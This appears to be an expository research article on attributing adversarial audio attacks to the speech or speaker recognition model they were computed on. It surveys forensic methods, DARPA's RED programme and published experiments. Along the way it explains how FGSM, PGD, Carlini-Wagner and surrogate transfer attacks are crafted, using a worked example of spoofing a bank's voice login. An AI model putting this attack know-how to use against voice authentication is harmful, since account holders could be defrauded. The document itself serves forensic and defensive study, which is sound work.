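# Identifying the victim model behind an adversarial audio attack

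## Audio attacks, victim models and the question of attribution

An adversarial audio attack makes a small change to a recording that causes a speech or speaker recognition system to err, while a human listener notices little or nothing. The attacker computes the change by adjusting the recording until a neural network, the *victim model*, gives a wrong answer. *Victim attribution* is the attempt to identify that network, or at least its type, from the altered recording. The idea is recent, and there is little direct evidence from audio. Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, tested it on four speaker identification networks, and no comparable test on speech recognition seems to exist. Most other conclusions have to be inferred from related work, mainly on images.

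### How speech and speaker recognition work

Speech recognition converts a waveform into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that form a transcript. Speaker recognition analyzes the voice rather than the words. It has two modes, which *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1:1 and 1:N. Verification (1:1) compares a recording with one claimed identity and accepts or rejects the claim. Identification (1:N) compares the recording with every enrolled speaker and returns a name.

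The recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate, three seconds of speech make 48,000 numbers. Software cuts the list into short overlapping frames and measures how the energy of each frame spreads over the frequency bands. The neural network receives the resulting spectral features, usually filter-bank energies or MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a more compressed description of the same spectrum). *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which an encoder computes a vector for each frame, a pooling layer takes the mean and standard deviation of those vectors over the whole recording, and further layers reduce the result to a single *embedding*, which is a list of 256 numbers in the paper's speaker system. An identification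 network ends by computing one raw score, or *logit*, for each known speaker, and the speaker with the highest score is chosen. A speech recogniser omits the pooling because it has to produce words in order.

The embedding is enough for verification. *CBW* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the system averages the embeddings of several utterances into a voiceprint at enrolment. At login, it accepts the caller if the embedding of the new recording is similar enough to that voiceprint. Similarity commonly means the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

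*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) lists banking among the uses of voice authentication. An attacker might want to get into the account of a customer who logs in to her bank by voice. He could have a few recordings of her from the internet and a speaker model that anyone can download, but no access to the bank's software.

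### The perturbation and its size

The attacker starts from a recording x, say of his own voice, and adds a signal δ of the same length:

x' = x + δ

The signal δ is the *adversarial perturbation* and the altered recording x' is the *adversarial example*. To keep δ hard to hear, he holds its size below a limit ε, and for size he uses a norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δₜ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and when p = 2, it is the Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single sample. The L0 "norm", which the formula does not strictly cover, counts the samples that change.

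Suppose full volume is 1 and δ shifts each of the 48,000 samples by 0.001. Its L0 norm is 48,000, its L1 norm 48, its L2 norm about 0.22 and its L∞ norm 0.001. A single click of height 0.22 has almost the same L2 norm, but its L∞ norm is 220 times as large. The norm that the attacker limits therefore affects the kind of sound added. A tight L0 limit permits a few isolated spikes, while a tight L∞ limit permits faint noise over the whole recording. Villalba and colleagues call the choice of norm the "threat model" of an attack, a term that most writers use for everything the attacker knows and wants. None of these norms measures audibility. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge a similar limitation for images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and sound is no easier, because a loud passage masks noise that would be easy to hear in a pause.

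### Three attack algorithms

Here g is the victim model, y is the correct answer and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and raises the loss by changing the input x. The attack needs the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for each sample of the recording, the rate at which the loss changes as that sample increases. Backpropagation, the routine used to train neural networks, can also compute this gradient with little computation.

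The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images, takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(g(x), y))

The victim model enters once, through the gradient at the clean recording, which determines whether each sample goes up or down by ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

δᵢ₊₁ = Π( δᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(g(x + δᵢ), y)) )

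Here α is the step size, and Π projects δ back inside the permitted norm whenever a step takes it outside. PGD computes a new gradient from the victim model at every step, so the final δ depends on the model's behaviour along a path through the space of recordings. The speech attacks of Villalba and colleagues took between 10 and 100 steps, and each attack started from several random points and kept the result with the highest loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be.

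The Carlini-Wagner attack does away with the fixed limit and looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

D is the distance in the chosen norm, and f is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They build f by comparing the victim model's logit for the target answer with its highest logit for any other answer, so the model's logits determine how large the perturbation must be.

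FGSM and PGD as written are *untargeted* attacks. They push the model away from the right answer, and any wrong answer counts as success. The attacker at the bank needs one particular wrong answer, so his attack is *targeted*. He runs the customer's recordings through the public model to get her voiceprint. He then replaces the loss with the similarity between that voiceprint and the embedding of x', and takes steps that increase it.

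### Attacks without the parameters

All three algorithms need the victim model's parameters, and an attack with that access is called a *white-box* attack. Joshi and colleagues point out that white-box attacks have become feasible because many pre-trained models are freely available. The bank's parameters are private, so the attacker has to mount a *black-box* attack, either by querying the bank's model or by using a surrogate.

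In a query-based attack, the attacker submits recordings to the system itself and uses the similarity scores it returns to estimate which changes help. Hwang and colleagues say that FakeBob, an earlier attack of this sort, needs 10,000 queries or more. Their own attack needs about 500, or 50 in one variant, but it synthesises a whole utterance instead of altering an existing recording, so it leaves no δ in the sense defined above. Some attacks use only the system's decision to accept or reject. Kamel and colleagues reserve "black-box" for these attacks and call access to scores "grey-box", but "black-box" more commonly covers both.

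In a surrogate attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a model he has and hopes that it also works on a target model he does not have. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes this setting for speech recognition. The attacker has full access to a public surrogate but no access to the target, and does not use the target while making the attack. The success of a perturbation on a second model is called *attack transfer*, and Kamel and colleagues regard it as the main way in which black-box attacks succeed in practice. The method in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also shows a limit of the formula x' = x + δ. It perturbs an internal representation of the speech and rebuilds the sound with a vocoder, a network that turns such representations back into a waveform. The difference between the old and new waveforms therefore need not be small or look like added noise.

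### Victim model, target system and attacker

The attacker at the bank takes the surrogate route: he computes x' on the public model, calls the login line and plays the recording. If the bank's fraud team later wants to know what happened, it has three separate things to identify. The victim model is the public model on the attacker's computer. The target system is the bank's login, with its own network, its stored voiceprint of the customer and its threshold. The attacker is the person who made the recording and placed the call. Of these three, only the victim model appears in the formulas for δ.

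What is unknown depends on where the recording turns up. The bank knows the target system because it is the bank's own. Police who found the same file on a seized laptop would not know the target, and identifying the victim model would not tell them, because attackers who cannot access the target use a surrogate instead. Identifying a public model also does not single out a suspect, because anyone able to download it could have used it.

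The victim model can also be the target system itself. This happens in a query-based attack, where the attacker uses the bank system's answers to shape δ, and it would happen if the attacker had stolen the bank's model. In the case of theft, identifying the victim model would alert the bank to a leak. In an intermediate case, which is probably common, the company has built its login on a public model and the attacker picks the same one, so the attacker has the right network without having broken in anywhere. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test protocol for automated voice agents, authenticates account holders with such a model, an open speaker-embedding model with a similarity threshold of 0.68. There may also be more than one victim model, since attackers can compute a single perturbation on several surrogates to make it transfer better.

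The field uses the word "victim" inconsistently. Joshi and colleagues call the networks under attack victim models. This causes no confusion in a white-box experiment, where the model under attack is also the one used to craft the attack. Hwang and colleagues use "victim" to mean the customer whose voice the attacker imitates.

### From detecting an attack to naming the attacker

An investigator with a suspicious recording can put five questions to it, roughly in order of difficulty:

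1. Is there an attack in the recording at all?
2. Which attack algorithm produced the perturbation?
3. To which family of models does the victim model belong?
4. Which exact model is it, down to the trained parameters?
5. Who did it?

The number of possible answers grows down the list. Detection has two, and a handful of algorithms and their variants account for most of the research. Families of speaker networks, such as those built on ResNet (a design borrowed from image recognition) or on ECAPA-TDNN (a design made for speakers), are still few enough to enumerate. Exact models are too numerous, because the same design trained on other data, or from another random starting point, has different parameters and therefore different gradients. The attack algorithm can also obscure evidence of the model. An FGSM perturbation moves nearly every sample by exactly ε whatever network supplied the gradient,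 so a method for recognising the network has to find its evidence in the pattern of signs. The waveform can at best narrow down who carried out the attack, and identifying them further requires ordinary investigation of call records, accounts and devices.

The order is expected but not guaranteed. If an attack uses a new algorithm against a well-known model, the model might be easier to identify than the algorithm.

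### Closed sets, open sets and measures of success

A *closed-set* method chooses among a fixed list of candidate models, while an *open-set* method may also answer that the victim model is none of them. Kamel and colleagues observe that, in speaker identification, a closed-set system has to assign a name even to an impostor. *HyVox* (2026), which describes speaker identification for low-power devices, uses the usual remedy of accepting the best-scoring enrolled speaker only if the score clears a threshold. For a guest, who is not enrolled, the only correct result is rejection. Likewise, a closed-set attribution method that knows four public models will name one of them even if the attacker used a fifth. Investigators can rarely be sure that their list is complete, so closed-set results make a method look better than it would be in practice.

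*Accuracy*, the share of recordings that a method gets right, is meaningful only when compared with chance. Guessing among four equally frequent candidates succeeds 25 percent of the time, and among eight, 12.5 percent. Joshi and colleagues reported 72.28 percent accuracy for four victim models, which is well above chance, and 86.48 percent for eight types of attack, which is even further above the chance rate for eight. If one candidate accounts for most of the test recordings, accuracy has to be compared with that candidate's share instead, because a classifier could match that share by always naming the same candidate.

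Accuracy also doesn't show which models a method gets wrong. A method that always recognises three of four equally frequent models but never recognises the fourth has an accuracy of 75 percent. A *confusion matrix* shows how the errors are distributed. It has a row for each true model and a column for each model named, and each cell gives the share of the row's recordings that received that name, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. If two models of the same family have large entries in each other's columns, the method often confuses them, but it may still be good at naming the family.

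Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recording has been attacked, need other measures. A detector gives each recording a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean recordings. The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The *equal error rate* (EER) describes performance at a single threshold. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), a study of speaker verification, defines it as the point where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, or as nearly so as a finite set of scores allows. A lower EER is better, and 50 percent is chance.

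Joshi and colleagues give all three figures for one attack detector: an AUC of 0.982, an accuracy of 93.7 percent and an EER of 6.34 percent. The accuracy and EER add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding, as they must if accuracy is measured at the equal-error threshold. At that threshold the detector would raise a false alarm on about six in every hundred honest callers, which is more than a bank would tolerate. A bank would have to set the threshold higher, and the detector would then miss more than 6.34 percent of attacks.

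### DARPA's programme on reverse engineering deceptions

Much of the interest in these questions goes back to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which invited proposals for its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) programme in July 2020. According to the official notice, SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), DARPA wanted techniques that automatically recover the "toolchains" behind an attack, meaning the tools and processes used to produce it. The programme covered falsified images, video, audio and text as well as adversarial attacks on machine learning. Its first phase was to produce algorithms to identify toolchains, and its second was to build large databases of them for attribution and defence.

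Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) relays DARPA's account of what an attack might reveal about the adversary. A slightly modified public toolchain would suggest enough skill to adapt existing tools, while an attack unlike anything known might point to high skill and considerable resources. DARPA's official notice claims only that such information "may aid in identifying an adversary". The agency also warned that a real toolchain could include tools meant to obscure the deception.

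The notice does not mention victim models, but in an adversarial attack the victim model is as much a part of the toolchain as the algorithm, and a record that left out either would be incomplete. The long-term aims were also more demanding than a closed-set test. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA wanted methods that need little or no prior knowledge of a particular toolchain, learn its signature from a few attacks, and automatically group related attacks into families.

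RED funded work by Villalba and colleagues and by Joshi and colleagues, both from Johns Hopkins University, under the same contract. Villalba and colleagues borrowed DARPA's term *attack signature* for the short vector that a neural network extracts from a recording to describe the attack in it.

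## Why a perturbation could reveal the model it was computed on

Every attack algorithm takes the victim model as one of its inputs. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, write the perturbation as δ = A(x, θ, ε), where A is the algorithm, x the clean input, θ the victim model's parameters and ε the permitted size of the perturbation. A different θ will usually give a different δ, so δ holds some information about θ. How much it holds, and whether anyone can recover it, depends on how the gradient changes as it is propagated from the model's output back to the waveform.

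### From the loss back to the waveform

Split the victim model into two parts. F is the front end, which turns the waveform x into spectral features z = F(x), and g will from here on mean only the network behind it. The chain rule of calculus then gives

∇ₓL = J_F(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(g(z), y)

J_F(x) is the Jacobian of the front end, a matrix with a row for each feature and a column for each sample. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that sample. The transpose of J_F(x) converts a gradient over features into a gradient over samples. The network and its training affect the right-hand factor, the gradient over features. For a given recording, the left-hand factor, the transposed Jacobian, depends only on the front end's settings. The claims below about the two factors are derived for a typical design, not measured on speech attacks.

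The front end typically splits audio into 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart. At 16 kHz, each frame has 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the previous one. Each sample therefore lies in two or three frames, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. For each frame, the front end computes a spectrum, with one complex number Xₖ for each frequency k, and squares its magnitude. Backpropagation through this step multiplies each Xₖ by a real number cₖ and converts the result back into a waveform. A frame's contribution to the gradient is therefore the speech in that frame passed through an equaliser, and the network affects it only through the gains cₖ, which may be negative.

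The mel filter bank limits those gains. It adds up the energy of neighbouring frequencies into overlapping bands, often 80 of them, narrow at the bottom of the spectrum and wide at the top, and the front end takes the logarithm of each band's energy. Up to a constant factor,

cₖ = Σⱼ Hⱼₖ · uⱼ / mⱼ

where Hⱼₖ is the weight of frequency k in band j, mⱼ is the energy in the band, and uⱼ is the gradient that the network returns for its logarithm. At 100 frames a second the network supplies 8,000 numbers to determine the gradient at 16,000 samples. So the gradient cannot point just anywhere: for a given recording, at least half of the conceivable directions are out of reach. With 40 MFCCs per frame instead of 80 bands, three quarters are. Models with the same front end share this restriction, and a perturbation might therefore give away the front end even if it gave away nothing about the network.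 Networks that read the waveform directly have learned filters in place of F, and the argument does not apply to them.

The division by mⱼ comes from the logarithm. A band that is 20 decibels quieter than another has a tenth of its amplitude and a hundredth of its energy, so for the same uⱼ the gradient in the quieter band is ten times as large. Gradients are therefore concentrated in quiet bands and pauses, though the small floor that front ends commonly apply before taking the logarithm limits this effect. Every model with log features shows this pattern, so it does not help tell such models apart.

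Striding and pooling happen inside the network. A convolution with stride 2 computes an output at every other frame. If its kernel is three frames wide, half of the input frames contribute to two outputs and the other half to only one, and on the way back they receive gradients from two outputs or one accordingly. That leaves a ripple with a period of 20 milliseconds, and further strided layers add ripples of 40 and 80. The ripple depends on the design of the network more than on its training, so it could be evidence of the family. Pooling over time has a different effect. For a speaker network that pools by mean and standard deviation, the gradient at frame t of the encoder's output hₜ is

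(1/T) · (a + b · (hₜ − μ)/s)

where T is the number of frames, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the hₜ, and a and b are the gradients with respect to μ and s. All frames get the same vector a, plus a part that grows with the frame's distance from the average. An attack on such a network therefore tends to work on the whole recording at once, whereas in a speech recogniser, which omits this pooling, the gradient can vary freely from word to word.

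### What the attack algorithm keeps of the gradient

How much of the gradient survives in the perturbation depends on the norm the attacker uses to limit its size. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derives the best perturbation under each norm, assuming the loss is nearly linear around x. Under an L2 limit, it is the gradient rescaled to length ε, which preserves the relative sizes of all the entries. Under an L∞ limit, it is ε times the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, which leaves one bit per sample. Under an L1 limit, it changes only the samples where the gradient is largest, so it shows only the locations and signs of a few peaks. An L2 attack is therefore the most useful to an investigator. The sign operation is especially damaging in speech because making tiny and large entries equal in size pushes δ out of the restricted set of directions that the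 front end allows.

Signs alone can still say a good deal. As an illustration, suppose that at each sample the gradients of two models are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ. The FGSM signs then agree on a share

1 − arccos(ρ)/π

of the samples. The reason is geometric. Two such variables behave like the projections of one random arrow onto two fixed axes that stand at an angle of arccos(ρ) to each other, and the chance that the projections have opposite signs is that angle divided by π. At ρ = 0.1 the signs agree on about 53 percent of samples, and at ρ = 0.9 on about 86 percent.

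The signs of two unrelated gradients would agree on about 50 percent of samples. If the 48,000 samples in a three-second recording were independent, this share would have a standard deviation of only 0.23 percentage points. An agreement of 53 percent would then be about 13 standard deviations above chance, so even a very weak relation between two models would be easy to detect.

But the samples are not independent. The gradient in a frame is filtered speech, with hundreds of samples determined by only 80 numbers, and much of its energy sits in a few quiet bands, so neighbouring samples rise and fall together. If the signs moved in blocks of 100, the recording would contain 480 independent comparisons instead of 48,000. The standard deviation would then be 2.3 points, and a score of 53 percent could easily arise by chance. An investigator would have to estimate the effective number of comparisons,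 for instance by comparing δ with the gradients of many models that certainly had no part in the attack. This would also correct the 50 percent baseline. Models trained to do the same task on similar speech are likely to have somewhat similar gradients, so a model that wasn't used in the attack may well score above 50 percent.

### Recomputing gradients or learning from labelled attacks

Two methods of attribution follow from the formula for δ. An investigator who has the candidate models can repeat the attack's calculation on each one and see which model's gradient matches δ. An investigator who has only attacks labelled with their victim models must train a classifier and hope that it learns whatever regularities the models leave in the perturbations.

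| | To recompute gradients | To train a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Victim models | The parameters of every candidate | Attacks labelled with the model behind them |
| Clean recording | Needed to obtain δ = x' − x | Optional, at a possibly large cost in accuracy |
| Loss and target | Needed, since they determine the gradient | Training attacks should use similar ones |
| Step size and count | Needed to replay an iterative attack | Training attacks should cover the likely range |
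| Random start | Unknown, so the investigator has to try many | Not needed |

For single-step FGSM, if every input to the attack is known, recomputing the perturbation nearly proves which model was used. The right model reproduces the sign of δ at almost every sample, while a model with ρ = 0.9 matches it at only 86 percent. The bank in the earlier example doesn't have all of those inputs. It knows which customer the caller impersonated, and so roughly the target of the attack, but not which of her recordings the attacker used for the voiceprint. It also lacks the clean recording of the attacker's own voice. Police with the attacker's laptop might find that file alongside the altered one.

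*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) suggests how much accuracy is lost when the original input is unavailable, though its experiments used images and identified the attack algorithm instead of the victim model. A network that received the perturbations themselves sorted them into 17 classes of algorithm and strength with 99.4 percent accuracy. A network of the same design that received the attacked images reached 54.84 percent.

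Replaying an iterative attack also requires guessing its settings. Villalba and colleagues drew ε for their speech attacks from the range 0.000003 to 0.03 and the step size α from 0.000001 to 0.005, and gave each PGD attack two to five random starts. Two PGD runs on the same model can end in different places, so rerunning the attack will not reproduce δ exactly, even on the right candidate. Their iterative FGSM is easier to replay because it starts from zero and takes 1.25 · ε/α steps. Under an L∞ limit, the largest sample of δ gives ε, so only α has to be guessed.

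An investigator can avoid replaying the attack if it ran long enough to converge. At a maximum of the loss under an L∞ limit, no permitted change to any sample can raise the loss to first order. So wherever the victim model's gradient *at x'* is not zero, δ must be at its limit and have the gradient's sign. For a Carlini-Wagner attack with squared L2 distance, δ must be proportional to the gradient of −f at x'. Both conditions are exact only if the attack fully converged, and approximate if the attacker stopped early. The investigator can check them without knowing the attack's starting point or number of steps, but still needs δ and the right loss. Using the wrong loss would combine the gradients of the logits in the wrong proportions, so the true victim model could fail the test.

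A published method resembles this candidate-model test but does not recompute gradients. *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, considers a company that sells slightly different copies of one image classifier. A malicious buyer computes an attack on his own copy and uses it against the others, and the company, which holds all the copies, wants to identify the one he used. Each copy adds the output of a shared classifier to a small contribution from its own second network, the *tracer*. The company trains each tracer to react strongly to slight noise, so that an attack computed on a copy will exploit its tracer. To trace an attacked image, the company feeds it to every copy, takes the two classes with the highest scores (presumably the false label and the true one) and computes how strongly each tracer favours the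 first over the second. The copy with the largest difference is the suspect. The company needs neither the clean image nor the attack's settings.

This procedure traced up to 98.0 percent of attacks among five copies, where guessing would trace 20 percent. That accuracy depends heavily on the planted tracers. It fell to 31.8 percent when Fang and colleagues trained the tracer to be much less sensitive to noise. Public speaker models have no tracers, but models that different teams trained separately differ more than copies of one classifier do. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) also marks each copy in advance, using a random mask, and offers one tracing method for investigators who have the original input and another for those who do not. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users*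 (2021) proposes changing each copy's parameters so that attacks computed on it carry an imprint the seller can look up.

The classifier approach doesn't need the candidates' parameters. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) describes a classifier that could distinguish which architecture an image perturbation was computed on when the attack algorithm was held fixed. The same approach failed to recover how far the DeepFool attack was set to overshoot the decision boundary. In that experiment, at least, the model was easier to identify than the attacker's choice of settings. However, a classifier learns whatever separates its training classes, which may be an accident of how the attacks were generated.

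### Gradient alignment and transfer

An attacker who uses a surrogate needs his perturbation to transfer, and Demontis and colleagues show what this requires. Write ∇L̂ for the surrogate's gradient and ∇L for the target's. Under an L2 limit, and with the loss again nearly linear, a perturbation computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss by a fraction

R = (∇L̂ · ∇L) / (‖∇L̂‖₂ ‖∇L‖₂)

of what the same attack computed on the target itself would achieve. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and Demontis and colleagues call it *gradient alignment*. At R = 1 the attacker loses nothing by using a surrogate, and at R = 0 his perturbation does no more to the target, to first order, than random noise would on average.

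R is also the number an investigator computes in the candidate-model test. A one-step L2 perturbation is the victim model's gradient rescaled, so its cosine with the victim's gradient is 1 and its cosine with any other candidate's gradient is R. Closer alignment between two models' gradients therefore makes an attack more likely to transfer between them and makes the models harder to tell apart.

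This need not matter much with a perfect copy of δ, since 100 percent agreement is still different from 86 percent, but it matters when δ is uncertain. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the investigator's estimate of δ has the wrong sign at a random 40 percent of samples. The true victim model then agrees with the estimate on 60 percent of samples, compared with 50.6 percent for a model with ρ = 0.1 and 57.1 percent for a model with ρ = 0.9. The victim's margin is 9.4 points over the first model but only 2.9 over the second, which is hardly more than one standard deviation if the signs come in blocks of 100.

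Demontis and colleagues tested the relation on handwritten digits and Android malware, using support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks. For the digits, they trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, computed R for every pair, and compared it with the correlation between the perturbations computed on the two models. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had more similar perturbations, and attacks transferred better between them. These models are much smaller than speech recognition models, and the linear approximation is more accurate for small, strongly regularised models than for deep ones.

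The prediction about attribution also has some support from images. Fang and colleagues traced every attack that worked only on its source copy, but 75 to 94 percent of those that also worked on another copy. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a different secret "key" into each of four networks and trained a classifier to identify which network had produced an FGSM image. Its precision was 90 percent for two networks with distinctive keys, but only 53 and 56 percent for two whose keys were nearly the same.

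Transfer depends on the size of the target's own gradient as well as on alignment. A larger gradient means a higher loss on the target, whatever surrogate the attacker used. An attack may therefore transfer because the target is fragile, but still be easy to attribute. Shumailov and colleagues found that attacks between their two similar networks lost almost none of their effectiveness in one direction but transferred less well in the other. R cannot explain this difference, because it has the same value in both directions.

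A third factor Demontis and colleagues analyse is how much the surrogate's loss changes when it is retrained on another sample of the same data. The loss of simple, strongly regularised models changes less, and these models made better surrogates for attacks of this kind. A careful attacker who picks such a surrogate in order to succeed therefore also seems to reveal less about which trained instance he used. But perturbations computed on simple models had to be larger to work, which should make them easier to recover from the recording.

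### Limits in principle

If two models have the same gradients on every recording that the attacker might alter, they yield the same perturbations, and no method can tell them apart. A network's parameters can change without changing the function it computes, for example if someone renumbers its hidden units, or doubles the weights and biases feeding a ReLU layer (which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero) and halves the weights leading out of it. Attribution "down to the trained parameters" can therefore only mean attribution to the function that the parameters compute. Sign-based attacks make models slightly harder to tell apart, since they also discard the overall scale of the gradient. In practice, the troublesome case is probably a public model that a company has lightly retrained for its own customers, with gradients close to those of the original.

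Some attacks do not use gradients. Of the seven algorithms that Yao and colleagues compare, six use the victim model's gradients or estimate them from its outputs. The seventh, SquareAttack, is a random search that tries changes and keeps those that help, so the victim model affects δ only through decisions to keep or discard a change. Each decision supplies at most one bit, so five hundred queries can put at most 500 bits about the model into δ, against up to 48,000 signs from a single FGSM step on three seconds of speech. Attribution could still succeed, since ten bits would be enough to pick one model out of a thousand. But many of the decisions would be the same for any competent model, and the investigator does not see the changes that the attacker discarded. Fang and colleagues measured a milder version of the effect with SurFree, an attack that explores the decision boundary geometrically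 and estimates no gradient. With the weakest setting of their tracers, they traced 83.3 percent of SurFree attacks on one network, against 94.4 to 97.3 percent for three attacks that follow gradients or the boundary by random probing.

When the attacker computes δ on several models together, there is more than one victim model to identify. If the attacker adds k uncorrelated gradients of equal size, one from each model, the sum has a correlation of 1/√k with each gradient. By the earlier formula, the FGSM signs then agree with each model on 75 percent of samples for two models and 67 percent for four. An investigator who expects a single victim might see 75 percent agreement and conclude that the tested model is only related to the true victim. Fang and colleagues let two buyers combine their copies to attack the rest, and tracing accuracy fell from 98.0 to 50.0 percent. They then retrained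 the common classifier separately for each copy, so that the copies had different gradient directions. Accuracy under the same joint attack returned to 97.5 percent, which is consistent with aligned gradients having caused the drop.

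## Experiments that identify the attack algorithm from speech

Researchers have attributed speech attacks by training classifiers on labelled attacks, and nobody seems to have done it by recomputing gradients on candidate models. They began with the attack algorithm, which is easier to identify than the victim model. Joshi and colleagues later trained the same kind of classifier to identify victim models, so its behaviour and weaknesses are relevant to that task too.

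### Attack signatures

Villalba and colleagues hoped that a network that compresses a voice into a short vector could do the same for an attack. They trained the architecture of their speaker recognition system, which uses an encoder called Thin-ResNet34, on recordings labelled by attack instead of by speaker. The attack signature is the vector that the network computes just after pooling. It has 10 numbers, a size they chose by trial, compared with 256 for a voice.

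The training loss, additive angular margin softmax, groups the vectors of the same attack into tight clusters. The output layer holds one learned direction for each class and scores a recording by the cosine of the angle between its vector and each direction. For the correct class, the loss adds a margin of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the angle before taking the cosine, so the loss becomes small only when the vector is clearly closer to the correct direction than to the others. Because of this clustering, two signatures can be compared directly, even if the attack behind them was not among the training classes.

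The recordings came from VoxCeleb2, a corpus of celebrity speech collected from YouTube. Villalba and colleagues trained a speaker classification network on 90 percent of each speaker's recordings, kept the rest for testing, and then attacked the network. They used eight combinations of algorithm and norm: FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD under L1, L2 and L∞ limits, and Carlini-Wagner (CW) under L0, L2 and L∞. For each combination, they drew a random quarter of the recordings. Unattacked speech, which they call *benign*, made up a ninth class.

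They also drew the settings of every attack at random to cover a wider range of possible attacks. The size limits for FGSM and PGD followed a log-uniform distribution, so each factor of ten in the range was equally likely. For CW they varied the optimiser's learning rate, the number of iterations and the "confidence", a number from 0 to 3 that sets how far the attack pushes past the point where the model first errs. They divided L1 norms by the number of samples and L2 norms by its square root to make the limits comparable between long and short recordings.

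Many attacks with such settings are too weak to work, and Villalba and colleagues kept only those that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This filter is realistic, since an attacker has little use for a failed attack, but it removes more attacks from some classes than from others. Joshi and colleagues used the same method in 2024 and list about 34,000 surviving CW-L2 attacks in their training set but only 16,000 PGD-L2 attacks. A CW attack can keep enlarging the perturbation until it succeeds, whereas a PGD attack with a tiny ε fails. The surviving FGSM and PGD attacks are therefore probably louder than the ones originally drawn, and a classifier could use loudness as a clue to the algorithm. The loudness an attack needs to succeed also depends on how fragile the attacked network is.

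### Which attacks the classifiers confuse

The network of Villalba and colleagues correctly classified 90.2 percent of recordings from attacks against speaker classification and, without retraining, 84.6 percent from attacks against speaker verification. The verification attacks involved new speakers from the older VoxCeleb1 corpus and targeted a yes-or-no decision instead of a choice of name. The small drop in accuracy is good evidence that attack signatures carry over from one task to another, but both sets of attacks used the same code and the same victim model architecture.

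In 2024 Joshi and colleagues compared two classifier architectures on eight attack types. They left out benign speech and again attacked a single speaker network. LightResNet34, their name for the 2021 design, reached the 86.48 percent accuracy mentioned earlier, and ECAPA-TDNN reached 84.79 percent. A classifier that always chose the largest class would have scored 17 percent.

| Attack | Recognised in 2021 (%) | Most frequent error in 2021 (%) | LightResNet34 in 2024 (%) | ECAPA-TDNN in 2024 (%) |
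|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L0 | 98.6 | Benign, 1.2 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| CW-L2 | 82.9 | CW-L∞, 11.4 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| CW-L∞ | 95.0 | CW-L2, 3.5 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| FGSM | 94.3 | Benign, 1.5 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 82.4 | PGD-L∞, 10.9 | 85.9 | 84.5 |
| PGD-L1 | 91.4 | PGD-L2, 6.2 | 91.7 | 74.4 |
| PGD-L2 | 42.7 | PGD-L1, 46.5 | 42.1 | 54.0 |
| PGD-L∞ | 74.6 | Iterative FGSM, 12.5 | 80.3 | 78.4 |

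The 2021 network recognised 98.8 percent of benign speech, which raised its average, so the lower total in 2024 does not mean that the classifier got worse. If LightResNet34 had done equally well on the 5,669 benign recordings in the 2024 test set, its accuracy would have been about 91 percent. If every class counts equally, the 2021 accuracy falls from 90.2 to 84.5 percent.

Most of the errors are between attacks that use similar calculations. Iterative FGSM is PGD under an L∞ limit without the random starting point, yet the network usually distinguished the two, which is more surprising than the errors. It may have relied on the number of steps, which Villalba and colleagues set differently for each attack.

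The formula for PGD suggests why PGD-L1 and PGD-L2 are confused with each other. As Villalba and colleagues write it, every step moves each sample up or down by the same amount α whatever the norm, and only the projection afterwards differs. Projecting onto an L2 limit shrinks all samples by the same factor. Projecting onto an L1 limit subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every sample, and sets a sample to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that amount. After one step from zero, all samples have the same magnitude, so the results of the two projections differ only in scale. Other differences appear only over further steps, as the L1 projection zeroes samples whose gradient keeps changing sign. Loudness does little to distinguish the attacks either, because the normalised L1 and L2 norms of a perturbation with equal magnitudes are the same. Random starting points complicate this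 explanation, which nobody seems to have tested.

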